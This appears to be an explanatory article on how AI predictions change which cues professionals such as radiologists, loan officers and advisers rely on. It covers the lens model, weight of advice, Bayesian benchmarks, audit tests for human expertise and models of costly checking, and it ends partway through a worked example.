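# How AI assistance changes which cues people use in decisions

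## What cues, advice and reliance are

Doctors, judges, recruiters and child-protection workers may now have a prediction from an AI system when they decide. They usually have other information too: a doctor has the patient's history, a recruiter has the interview, and a child-protection call screener has the caller's account. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists who study AI-assisted decisions ask, among other things, whether people who receive a prediction keep using this other information, stop using it, rely on it too heavily or use it better than before.

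Suppose a radiologist must judge whether a patient has pneumonia. She has a chest X-ray, a short clinical history that mentions four days of fever, and an AI system's estimate, based on the X-ray alone, that the probability of pneumonia is 40%. Without the AI, the fever might have tipped her decision. With the AI's estimate, she may read the history just as carefully, skim it, or read it but give it less weight. Her diagnosis alone does not show which she did. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put professional radiologists in a similar position and found that information the AI lacked improved their performance, while AI predictions on average did not.

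### The lens model

Psychologists can describe such a judgement with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik published in its classic form in 1952 as part of a theory of how organisms cope with an uncertain environment. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider, who took little interest in measurement; Brunswik made the idea quantitative.

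In the model, a judge cannot directly observe what she wants to know. A radiologist, for example, cannot see pneumonia itself, but she can use cues such as a shadow on the film, a fever or a cough. A *cue* is a piece of information about a case that can help to predict the right answer, which is called the *criterion*. The model can be drawn with the criterion on the left, the cues in a column in the middle, and the person's judgement on the right. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge on the judgement, like light passing through a convex lens.

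The strength of a line on the left is the cue's *ecological validity*, its correlation with the criterion, and the strength of a line on the right is *cue utilisation*, how strongly the cue relates to the person's judgement. The cues also correlate with one another; for example, patients with a fever are more likely to have a cough. Accuracy, which Brunswik called achievement, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the criterion over many cases.

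Kenneth Hammond applied the scheme to clinical judgement in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. Median achievement, measured against the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, was 0.47. Hammond also correlated each factor with the clinicians' estimates and with the IQ scores, to see which factors each clinician relied on and whether those factors predicted IQ.

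Researchers now commonly write the judgement as a weighted sum. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which uses the lens model to compare organisations with language models, gives it as

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

where J is the judgement, each C is a cue and each β is the weight on that cue. A *cue weight* is therefore how much a person's decision changes when one cue changes and the rest stay the same. If news of a fever would raise the radiologist's estimate from 30% to 45% with the same X-ray in front of her, the fever has a weight of 15 percentage points. With enough of her decisions, a researcher can estimate such weights by regression.

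The sum describes her behaviour without implying that she does any arithmetic. It also fits some judgements badly. If a fever matters to her only when the film shows a shadow, the fever has no single weight, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the importance of one cue may then be impossible to assess. People also often judge identical cues differently on different occasions.

Brunswik wrote that in a well-adjusted organism, cues should rank in the same order by use as by ecological validity (quoted in Wolf, 2005, *Brunswik's original lens model*). An AI prediction complicates this rule. The predicted probability is itself a cue, often a strong one, and it correlates with the other cues because the AI computed it from some of them. The shadow on the film predicts pneumonia as well as it did before, but once the AI has processed the film, the shadow may add little to what the radiologist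 learns from the probability. The fever can still add information because the AI did not use it. *Private information* is predictive information that the person has and the AI does not use.

### The judge-advisor experiment

A separate line of research measures how far people follow advice. Its standard procedure is the judge-advisor system, which Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), credit to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A person, the judge, gives a first answer to a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. The usual measure is

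weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge first answers 100, receives advice of 140 and then gives a final answer of 120. The judge has moved 20 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the *weight of advice* is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the judge had stayed at 100 and 1 if the judge had adopted 140.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again beside another student's estimate, with a bonus for accurate final answers. The mean weight of advice was only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. This hurt their accuracy, because someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should generally weight the two estimates equally. Yaniv argues that people can recall the reasons for their own answer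 but not the advisor's reasons. Similarly, a radiologist who sees only "40%" doesn't know the reasons behind it.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the person's first answer, because the denominator is zero. It therefore leaves out cases where an AI confirms what a person already thought and perhaps ends the search for further evidence. The procedure also assumes that people commit to an answer before they see the advice and that the advice appears automatically, so it measures how much weight people give advice but not whether they obtain it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) relaxed the second assumption. Its 69 participants made forecasts as city managers, with advice labelled as coming from a municipal AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When forecasts from both AI sources appeared automatically, participants kept roughly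 a third of the weight on their own first forecast. When they had to type in a code to see the personal assistant's forecast, some did not try and others tried and failed.

### Why reliance and cue use differ

Weight of advice measures *reliance*, which is how far a person's final answer follows the AI's advice, whatever the reason. It doesn't measure how the person uses other cues. Suppose two doctors each estimate how many hours a patient will stay in hospital. Both first answer 100, see an AI estimate of 140, and settle on 120. Each has a weight of advice of 0.5, even though Dr A based her first answer on the patient's history, which the AI did not have, and Dr B based his on the same test results that the AI used.

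If the history instead pointed to a stay 20 hours longer, Dr A's first answer would be 120. If she again went halfway to the advice, her final answer would be 130, which is 10 hours longer than before. Dr B's answer would still be 120. The history therefore affects her decision but not his, though by the usual measure they rely on the AI equally.

Averages over many cases can also hide differences in how people use advice. One doctor might move halfway to the advice every time. Another might move 90% of the way when the patient's history is unremarkable and 10% of the way when it contains something important that the AI lacked. If the two kinds of case are equally common, both doctors average 0.5, but only the second uses private information to decide how closely to follow the AI.

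In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to the conventional model of AI-assisted decisions, in which a person either accepts a recommendation or ignores it. They treat each piece of information from the AI as able to influence a person's reasoning in its own way, beyond whether the person relies on it.

The change in the history moved Dr A's answer by 20 hours before the advice and by 10 hours after it. Averaging her first answer with the AI's halved the weight of everything behind her own, even though she did not decide to disregard anything. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the history still adds once she has the AI's advice.

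### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives the right weight, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among people with the disease than among people without it.

Suppose one in ten of the radiologist's patients has pneumonia, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. An AI result like this one is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. That makes the odds 6 to 9, which is the 40% on her screen. A fever is three times as common in patients with pneumonia, so on its own it would make the odds 3 to 9, or 25%. If the two signals are independent, she should multiply the starting odds by both ratios. This gives 1/9 × 6 × 3 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance of pneumonia.

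Averaging the two probabilities would give her 32.5%, which is lower than the AI's figure alone, even though both signals point towards pneumonia. Averaging works well for two students guessing a date, but here it counts each signal at roughly half strength instead of adding their evidence together.

"Independent" has an exact meaning in this calculation. Among patients with pneumonia, a fever must be no more common when the AI's probability is high than when it is low, and the same must hold among patients without pneumonia. Where that fails, the general form is

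odds after both = odds before × ratio for the AI's output × ratio for the history once the AI's output is known

The last factor determines how much the history should change the radiologist's estimate once the AI's output is known. If it is 1, the history adds nothing, but if it is 3, the radiologist should still triple the odds, however high or low the AI's figure is.

A reasoner who applies this rule correctly cannot expect to do worse by having more information. I. J. Good proved a general version of this claim in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931, as had Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note. The argument is that someone who receives free information can still take whatever action she would have taken without it. She switches only when the information makes another action look better, so her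 expected result, averaged over everything she might learn, is at least as good as before.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines a signal's value of information as the expected performance of an ideal reasoner who has the signal, minus the best performance possible without it. No real decision-maker with the same signals can expect to outperform the ideal reasoner.

The guarantee holds only on average, so an AI prediction can still mislead an ideal reasoner in a particular case. It also requires that using the information take no time, effort or money and, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, that the person's choice not alter how likely the possible states of the world are. If these conditions hold and people still decide worse with AI advice than without it, the advice alone cannot explain the harm, and how they used it must be part of the cause. They may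 misjudge how accurate the AI is, since a user may have no way of knowing figures like the ratio of six in the example. They may also misjudge how far their own information overlaps with the AI's, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the guarantee fails when they do. Alternatively, the first condition may not hold, because reading a history takes time and people may spend less time on it once they have an answer.

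### Four possible effects of advice on a cue

With the benchmark in hand, it is possible to separate four things that advice can do to a cue.

The first is harmless *substitution*. The radiologist studies the shadow on the film less closely because the AI's probability already reflects it. If the AI extracted everything she would have from the shadow, then once she knows the AI's output, the ratio for the shadow is close to 1 and she loses nothing. A fall in a cue's weight is therefore not evidence of a mistake. In a passage that Wolf quotes, Brunswik described systems of "mutually substitutable" cues as a partial remedy for the weakness of each single cue.

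*Cue neglect* means giving too little weight to a cue that still adds predictive value once the advice is known. The fever should triple the odds, raising the radiologist's estimate from 40% to 67%, but she leaves it at 40%. The harm depends on her treatment threshold. If she treats any patient above 30%, she treats this one either way, but if she treats only above 50%, the patient misses treatment they should get.

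The same adjustment that was correct in the previous example can cause overweighting. Suppose the AI had used the fever as well as the film. The 40% would then already include the fever, and a radiologist who tripled the odds to reach 67% would count it twice. Her screen could look the same in both cases, so she cannot weight the fever correctly unless she knows what information the AI used.

Advice can also lead to better use of a cue. The radiologist might spend the time she saves on the film reading the patient's history. An unexpectedly high probability might prompt her to reread the notes and find a symptom she had overlooked.

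Several of these effects can occur in the same decision on different cues, and their consequences can offset each other. If a team's accuracy stays flat after it adopts an AI system, the team may be gaining from the AI's predictions while losing some of its members' knowledge.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Three established terms describe how people respond to automated advice, and all three are mainly about reliance.

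*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking of other information. The term comes from aviation research that Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. She gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew their gauges were always accurate. Yet they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.67 against 83.68, so automation bias can coexist with a net benefit.

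Economists now also use the term for giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, and they call giving it too little weight *automation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, found automation neglect.

*Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and found it especially strong after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

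*Algorithm appreciation*, a term from Logg and colleagues, is the opposite finding. When people judged from a photograph how heavy a stranger was, they gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 if it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 if it was labelled as other people's. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest because, as Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the aversion experiments who had not seen either forecaster perform chose the algorithm more often than the human.

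Neither result settles what the radiologist should do. In the main task of the aversion experiments, participants forecast the success of business-school applicants from the same applicant data the model used, so following the model did not mean ignoring information that only they had.

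## How to tell whether a person has dropped a cue

A researcher can test whether advice has displaced a cue by comparing how much the cue affects people's decisions with and without the advice. The usual way to estimate a cue's effect is *policy capturing*, in which a person judges many cases whose cues vary and the researcher regresses the judgements on the cues. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace the method to Hammond's use of the lens model for clinical judgement.

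### Comparing weights with and without AI

One regression can cover both conditions:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + A × (γ₀ + γ₁C₁ + γ₂C₂)

A is 1 when the person sees the AI's advice and 0 when she doesn't. β₁ is the weight of the first cue without the advice, and γ₁ is the change in that weight when she sees the advice. If advice is assigned to cases at random, a γ₁ clearly below zero means the advice made her judgements depend less on the cue.

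The test for a dropped cue has to be on γ₁ itself, with enough cases to estimate it, rather than on whether the cue is statistically significant in separate regressions with and without AI. A cue that is significant without AI and not significant with it may have the same weight in both conditions. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) describes a 1978 study in which seven expert livestock judges rated breeding pigs on 11 cues. By significance tests, they used 10.1 cues on average when each made 128 judgements, but only 0.9 when each made 16 judgements from photographs. Many of the cues were more strongly related to the judgements in the smaller set, but it had too few cases for the tests to detect them. In another of the paper's examples, with 30 cases and six cues, a cue with a standardised weight of about 0.3 had only a 42% chance of reaching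 significance.

Correlated cues are a separate problem because they often make statistical measures of a cue's importance disagree. For example, applicants with high incomes tend to have good credit histories. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight, which corresponds to the cue weight defined above, because it stays the same when the correlations between cues change. AI advice makes this problem worse by adding another correlated cue.

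### When a smaller weight is harmless

Suppose a loan officer scores applicants on their income and an interview. The bank then gives her an AI system whose output equals the applicant's income. The table shows her unaided score and two ways she might use the AI.

| | Her score | Total weight on income | Total weight on interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 income + 0.3 interview | 0.5 | 0.3 |
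| With AI, substitution | 0.4 AI + 0.1 income + 0.3 interview | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| With AI, neglect | 0.8 AI + 0.05 interview | 0.8 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the direct weight on income has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. A researcher who entered the AI's output as one more cue and looked only at the direct weights would conclude that she had largely stopped using income. But the AI's output is income, so an applicant with one more unit of income still gets a score 0.5 higher, and nothing is lost. The general rule is

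total weight = direct weight + (weight on the AI × the AI's weight on the cue)

The simplest way to estimate the total weight is to leave the AI's output out of the regression, and in this example it is the only way. The AI's output is identical to income here, so you can't use a regression to distinguish a weight of 0.4 on one and 0.1 on the other from any other pair that adds up to 0.5. To estimate the two weights separately, an experimenter would have to make the AI's output differ from income in some cases.

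In the third row, the interview's weight has fallen from 0.3 to 0.05, and the AI does not make up the difference because it never used the interview. This is cue neglect, provided that the interview still helps to predict repayment among applicants with the same income. Policy capturing cannot test this because it uses only the officer's judgements. The test requires a second regression, of the actual outcome on the same cues. *Determinants of linear judgment* uses both regressions. If the interview had no weight in the second, the officer would be right to drop it.

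Accuracy alone is a weak guide to whether a person has neglected a cue. Suppose that income and interview are uncorrelated and in standard units, and that the best possible prediction of repayment is 0.5 income + 0.3 interview. The neglectful score still has a correlation of 0.89 with that best prediction, even though the interview has lost five-sixths of its weight.

### Modelling advice as a change in weights

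Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, predicted people's decisions using a model whose weights can change. They recruited online workers to judge whether patients had diabetes from six features: gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index, blood glucose and HbA1c, a longer-term measure of blood sugar. The AI was 87% accurate. Of the 202 people whose data they kept, 53 worked without AI, 50 saw its recommendation and confidence immediately, 53 saw its recommendation after giving a first answer, and 46 saw only which two features had influenced the AI most. Each person judged 30 patients.

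The model first estimates, from the people without AI, how much weight people generally give each feature. For someone who sees the recommendation immediately, it then assumes

aided weights = unaided weights ± (the AI's confidence × a personal shift)

with a plus when the AI predicts diabetes and a minus when it does not. The personal shift contains one number for each feature. The version for delayed recommendations has two shifts, one for when the AI agrees with the person's first answer and another for when it disagrees. When people see only the highlighted features, the model instead estimates how far their attention moves to those features.

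Li and colleagues estimated the shifts from half of each person's decisions and used them to predict the other half. With immediate advice, their model predicted 80.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the best standard method. With delayed advice, the figures were 82.5% and 81.2%. With highlights alone, the model predicted 71.5% correctly, slightly fewer than an ordinary logistic regression (72.8%). Immediate advice produced larger shifts in the people who scored highest on a short test of reflective thinking, perhaps because they noticed how accurate the AI was.

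These results do not establish that people reweighed the features. The rival methods learned each person's habits from about 15 decisions, whereas the model started with what it had learned from the 53 people without AI, and its advantage over logistic regression was clearest when data were scarce. The model also requires a person's shifts to have the same sign for every feature, and every feature runs from 0 to 1. A positive shift therefore always moves the answer towards the AI's, so someone who ignored the features and leaned towards the AI could fit the model well. Because the shifts must share a sign, the model also cannot represent someone who responds to a recommendation by raising one feature's weight and lowering another's. The task gave people only the patient's profile, so the results cannot show whether AI changes how people use information from outside the record.

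### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

Another approach avoids the problem of direct and total weights by comparing cases that are identical on everything the algorithm uses. For example, suppose the algorithm uses only income. If a loan officer is choosing between applicants with the same income and approves the one who later repays, and does so far more often than chance would allow, she must be using information that income doesn't provide.

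Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. It asks whether the expert's decision still predicts the outcome once the algorithm's inputs are known, and it works as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors in the real data.
3. For each pair, toss a coin, and on heads swap the expert's two decisions. Count the errors again.
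4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

An expert who used only the algorithm's inputs, plus some random variation, would do about as well after the swaps as before. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well as the real ones, the expert must have used something else.

The team applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine patient characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure, to help decide who can safely go home. By accuracy alone, the physicians looked worse than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in retrospect. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would also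 have admitted 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with the 99% the physicians admitted.

The test nevertheless showed that the physicians used information that was not in the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the two patients' decisions could change the number of errors in only 44, because in the rest both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted the patient who needed care and sent the other home. By chance, they would have done so in about half. The physicians may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

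To detect a dropped cue, a researcher would run the test on decisions made with and without AI advice and compare the strength of the results. The comparison is needed because a person can pass the test while neglecting most of what a cue offers. The loan officer who gives the interview a weight of only 0.05 still ranks two applicants with equal incomes correctly if her scores contain no random variation. A person who uses the cue can also fail if the sample is too small. With only 100 pairs of patients, the emergency-room result fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

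Close matches are also hard to find when the input is something as complex as an X-ray. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with groups that "look the same" to a whole class of algorithms. Formally, a group qualifies if, for every algorithm f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group, where X is the input, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. In other words, none of the algorithms' predictions has more than a weak relation to the outcome there. If a person's predictions do track the outcome within the group, the person can improve on every algorithm in the class.

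They tried this with eight algorithms and three radiologists who looked for collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in 148 of the cases, nearly 30%, all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients in this group, although they also missed between 7% and 27% of the real collapses. They had no information beyond the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the same images differently. Five other radiologists decided the correct answers by majority vote, which may favour human readers if radiologists share habits that the algorithms lack.

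### What college advisers knew

A doctor's opinion doesn't change whether a patient has a disease, but many decisions do change the outcome, which makes the paired test harder to interpret. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues faced this problem in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), when they adapted the test to a programme at Georgia State University. Software there flagged students at academic risk, and five specially trained advisers logged their meetings and chose from 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counselling.

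In data on 424 students, Schechtman and colleagues paired students who had been similar at enrolment and swapped the advisers' recorded interventions within each pair. They checked whether the real interventions predicted high grades or enrolment in the next term better than the swapped ones did. They also tested for interventions that predicted bad outcomes, because a good adviser may concentrate on students in trouble.

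Five of the 20 interventions passed. Developing a degree plan predicted high grades, and recommending a schedule predicted that the student would enrol again. Asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about progress towards the degree all predicted lower grades. These five types made up 67% of the advisers' interventions, a share the study describes as potentially "expertly targeted". That estimate is generous because it counts every use of the five types, and all five results were only just significant after correction for the number of tests.

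A more basic difficulty is that an adviser's intervention can predict a student's outcome for two reasons. The adviser may have known something about the student, or the intervention itself may have helped or harmed them. Schechtman and colleagues prove that two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same data on students' records, interventions and outcomes, so we cannot tell from those data whether an adviser used hidden information to choose an action that worked because it suited that student.

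They therefore read the advisers' comments as well. One adviser had arranged a student's courses in nearby buildings because a health condition made walking difficult. Others called students who had missed appointments, which helps explain why that intervention predicted low grades. The comments also supported a less flattering explanation for the schedule result, which is that students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably already intend to come back.

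The data limit what the study can show about AI in two ways. The researchers paired students using what the university knew at enrolment, not later grades. An adviser who reacted to last term's grades would therefore appear to have hidden information, even though software could easily use those grades. The researchers also lacked both the software's past risk scores and comparable logs from advisers without the programme. The study suggests that advisers with algorithmic alerts still used other information, but it can't show whether they used as much of it as they would have without the alerts.

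### The value of unused information

Neither cue weights nor the paired test measures how much a neglected cue costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, put this cost in the units of the decision's payoff, such as money or forecasting error. They define the extra value of a cue V, given someone's decisions D, as

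ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

ACIV stands for agent-complementary information value, and R is the expected payoff of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who sees only what is in the brackets. ACIV is therefore the value of information again, but for someone who already knows the person's decisions. The reasoning is that any information a person uses must show up in her decisions, so if adding the cue raises the expected payoff, her decisions did not already capture everything it offers.

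To estimate the measure, a researcher trains one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the cue. The researcher then uses each model's predictions to choose the best action in each case. The estimate is the average difference in payoff between the two sets of actions.

In the loan example, a cue's value can be measured by how much it reduces squared error in predicting repayment. The interview is worth 0.09 to an ideal lender who otherwise knows only income. It is worth nothing to one who has the officer's unaided scores or her scores under substitution, because those scores already reflect it fully. It is worth 0.072 to one who has her neglectful scores, so the officer left about 80% of the interview's value unused.

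A high value on this measure means that the cue could help improve the decisions, but not necessarily that the person ignored it. In the same example, the officer relies heavily on income, yet it is also worth 0.072 given the neglectful scores, because anyone who knows both her score and the applicant's income can work out the interview result.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts how useful an AI will be. In an experiment, 421 people estimated house prices from six features, two of which had meaningless names and altered scales. One AI used all six features and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature AI so that both were about equally accurate. The six-feature AI had more to add to people's own estimates, but it helped only slightly more. It reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with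 5.96 for the four-feature AI.

They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have got by copying the AI.

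*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same data, examined individual cues. People working alone made poor use of a flickering face, the cue that the AI used best. When they saw the AI's prediction, their judgements captured more of this cue's value, but much of it remained unused. The AI made least use of whether the video showed a person with dark skin, which people's own judgements reflected more strongly. Seeing the AI's predictions did not noticeably change this link, so the advice did not displace the cue. The analysis measured how judgements varied with the researchers' labels, so it does not show that people deliberately used skin colour as evidence.

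### When some outcomes are missing

The paired test and the value measure both require data on how cases turned out. A bank, for example, only learns whether an applicant would repay if it grants the loan. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which is known as the *selective labels problem*.

The missing outcomes would make the paired test unusable, because a swap matters only when the officer approved one applicant and declined the other, and the declined applicant's outcome is always missing. They also distort estimates of how well a cue predicts outcomes. Applicants who interviewed badly got loans only if other evidence was strongly in their favour, so the interview will tend to look less predictive among approved applicants than it really is. A researcher could then conclude that officers who neglect the interview have harmlessly replaced it with other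 cues, when neglecting it is making their decisions worse.

The emergency-room study reduced the problem in two ways. It counted deaths and readmissions within 30 days, so it had outcomes even for patients the physicians sent home. For patients they admitted, a specialist usually decided whether the bleeding needed urgent treatment, so the physician's decision did not determine the outcome by itself. Experiments with known answers, such as past house prices, avoid the problem entirely. Policy capturing also avoids it because it doesn't use outcomes, but without outcomes it can't show whether a dropped cue was worth keeping.

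### Clicks, eye movements and notes

A fall in a cue's weight does not show whether the loan officer stopped reading the interview record because the AI had already given her an answer (*effort crowd-out*) or read the record and let the AI's figure override it. Crowd-out might call for changing when she sees the AI's output, whereas overriding concerns how she combines that output with the record.

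Click records can help show whether a person has dropped a cue. If the interview record opens only when she clicks on it, and she never does, its contents cannot have affected her decision unless she learned them elsewhere. A click is much weaker evidence that she used the record, since she may open it out of habit and disregard it. Eye tracking shows how long she looked at each part of the screen, and whether she looked before or after the AI's figure appeared. But she may look at a passage for a long time because it is important or only because it is hard to read. Clicks and eye movements also cannot separate substitution from neglect on their own.

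Written notes can reveal information that nobody thought to record as data, such as the student's difficulty walking. But notes are selective. The Georgia State advisers left 1,888 comments on 5,269 meetings, so a reason's absence from the notes is poor evidence that it played no part. Caseworkers' notes in child protection have the same limitation.

When people are asked how much weight they give each cue, their answers often differ from the weights in their decisions. They typically report using more cues than regressions detect, though Beckstead points out that some of the difference may come from regressions with too few cases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists other possible reasons: people may lack insight into their own judgements, they may judge inconsistently, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the person had in mind. For example, a loan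 officer who says she values reliability could be responding to how an applicant explained a missed payment, while the researcher's data contain only the applicant's years in their current job.

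## What people stop looking at once the AI has answered

Reading a patient's notes takes a few minutes, and ordering a test or phoning a former employer takes longer, so people must choose how much to find out before they decide. Seeing the AI's answer first changes what they can expect to gain from looking further. They may then miss a cue that would have changed their minds, though skipping it may still have been reasonable.

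### Checking as a costly choice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gives a simple model of this choice. A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good enough. She gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can find out the answer for certain, but the effort reduces her payoff by C.

Let p be the probability that the candidate is good, given what she knows so far. If she doesn't check, she picks the likelier answer, which leaves her wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Checking removes that risk, so she checks only if

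min(p, 1 − p) > C

Suppose C, the effort of checking a candidate, is 0.1 and half of all candidates are good. Without an AI, the recruiter checks every candidate and is always right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she still checks everyone, because the 20% risk of error is greater than 0.1. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the risk is only 5%, so she stops checking and one in 20 of her decisions is wrong. Her decisions are therefore less accurate with the better AI than with the weaker one or with none. She is still better off overall, because she loses 0.05 in accuracy but saves 0.1 in effort.

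Dell'Acqua proves that in this model accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI becomes more precise. Accuracy is perfect at both extremes, because the recruiter always checks when the AI is useless and never needs to when the AI is perfect. The result depends on two strong assumptions, that checking is all or nothing and that it takes the same effort however little doubt remains. In practice checking can be partial, as when a doctor skims a case file or stops reading halfway.

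### When people can look a little further

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, let the person choose how far to look. They use *rational inattention*, an approach from economics that began with Christopher Sims. In it, people choose how much information to take in and pay for it in effort. The cost usually depends on Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

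Here p(x) is the probability of each possible state of the world, such as "ill" or "healthy". H is zero when the person is certain and highest when every state is equally likely. The effort of looking is λ times the reduction in H she expects from it, so a higher λ means that the same information takes more effort to get.

When there are two states and a correct decision is worth 1, the solution is easy to describe. The person investigates until her confidence in one answer reaches

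e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

and she doesn't investigate at all if she is already more confident than that. If λ is 0.455, for example, her standard is 90%. A doctor who starts at 50% investigates until she is 90% sure one way or the other. If an AI's output first moves her to 70%, she has less left to do, but she still stops at 90%. If it moves her to 95%, she doesn't investigate, and she is right 95% of the time instead of 90%. She never settles for less than her own standard, so the harm in Dell'Acqua's model cannot occur.

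Advice can also make the doctor investigate more. The machine in this model provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the doctor has the same 90% standard. Without the machine, she is already 94% sure that any given patient is healthy, so she investigates no one and misses all 60. The machine then correctly rules out the disease in 800 patients. Of the 200 who remain, 60 are ill, and this 30% chance of illness leaves her uncertain enough to investigate. She diagnoses the disease in 50 patients, 45 of them correctly, and clears the other 150, of whom 15 are ill. Her correct decisions rise from 940 to 980, but she works harder and makes five false diagnoses instead of none. Boyacı and colleagues prove more generally that the machine in this model never lowers overall accuracy, though it can increase one type of error and the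 effort people make.

### Why a third state changes the result

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) examines how far this reassuring result extends. Its model allows any number of states and actions and any payoffs. The person's effort can equal the expected fall in any continuous, concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. The paper judges advice by the payoff from the final decision, without subtracting that effort, because a patient or an employer usually sees the decision but not the effort.

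Let G(b) be the expected payoff from the decisions of someone who starts with beliefs b and then looks as far as suits her. The effect of advice is

change in payoff = average of G(beliefs after the advice) − G(beliefs before it)

Chen and colleagues prove that no advice can make this negative if G is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. If G is not convex, some advice will lower the payoff. With only two states, G is always convex, so advice never makes decisions worse on average. This doesn't contradict Dell'Acqua's two-state theorem, because his fixed cost for certainty is not a cost of this kind.

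The guarantee fails when there are three states. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. With probability 0.3, the patient is at low risk and treatment helps a little (a payoff of 1). With probability 0.6, the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful (−3). With probability 0.1, the patient is severely ill and treatment helps a lot (3). Not treating always has a payoff of 0.

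Treating everyone would give an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2, so a doctor who knew nothing more would treat no one. With entropy costs and λ equal to 1, it pays her to investigate if the average of e^payoff over the three states is greater than 1. Here it is

0.3e¹ + 0.6e⁻³ + 0.1e³ ≈ 2.85

so she investigates, and ends up treating about 23% of patients.

Now an AI identifies every severely ill patient without error. The doctor treats those patients at once. Among the rest, one-third are at low risk and treatment would harm two-thirds, so the average becomes

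⅓e¹ + ⅔e⁻³ ≈ 0.94

This is below 1, so she stops investigating and treats none of them. The table shows the result for 1,000 patients, using the model's choice probabilities.

| | Patients | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (payoff 1) | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful (payoff −3) | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Severely ill (payoff 3) | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Payoff from decisions | | 364 | 300 |
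| Cost of investigating | | 244 | 0 |
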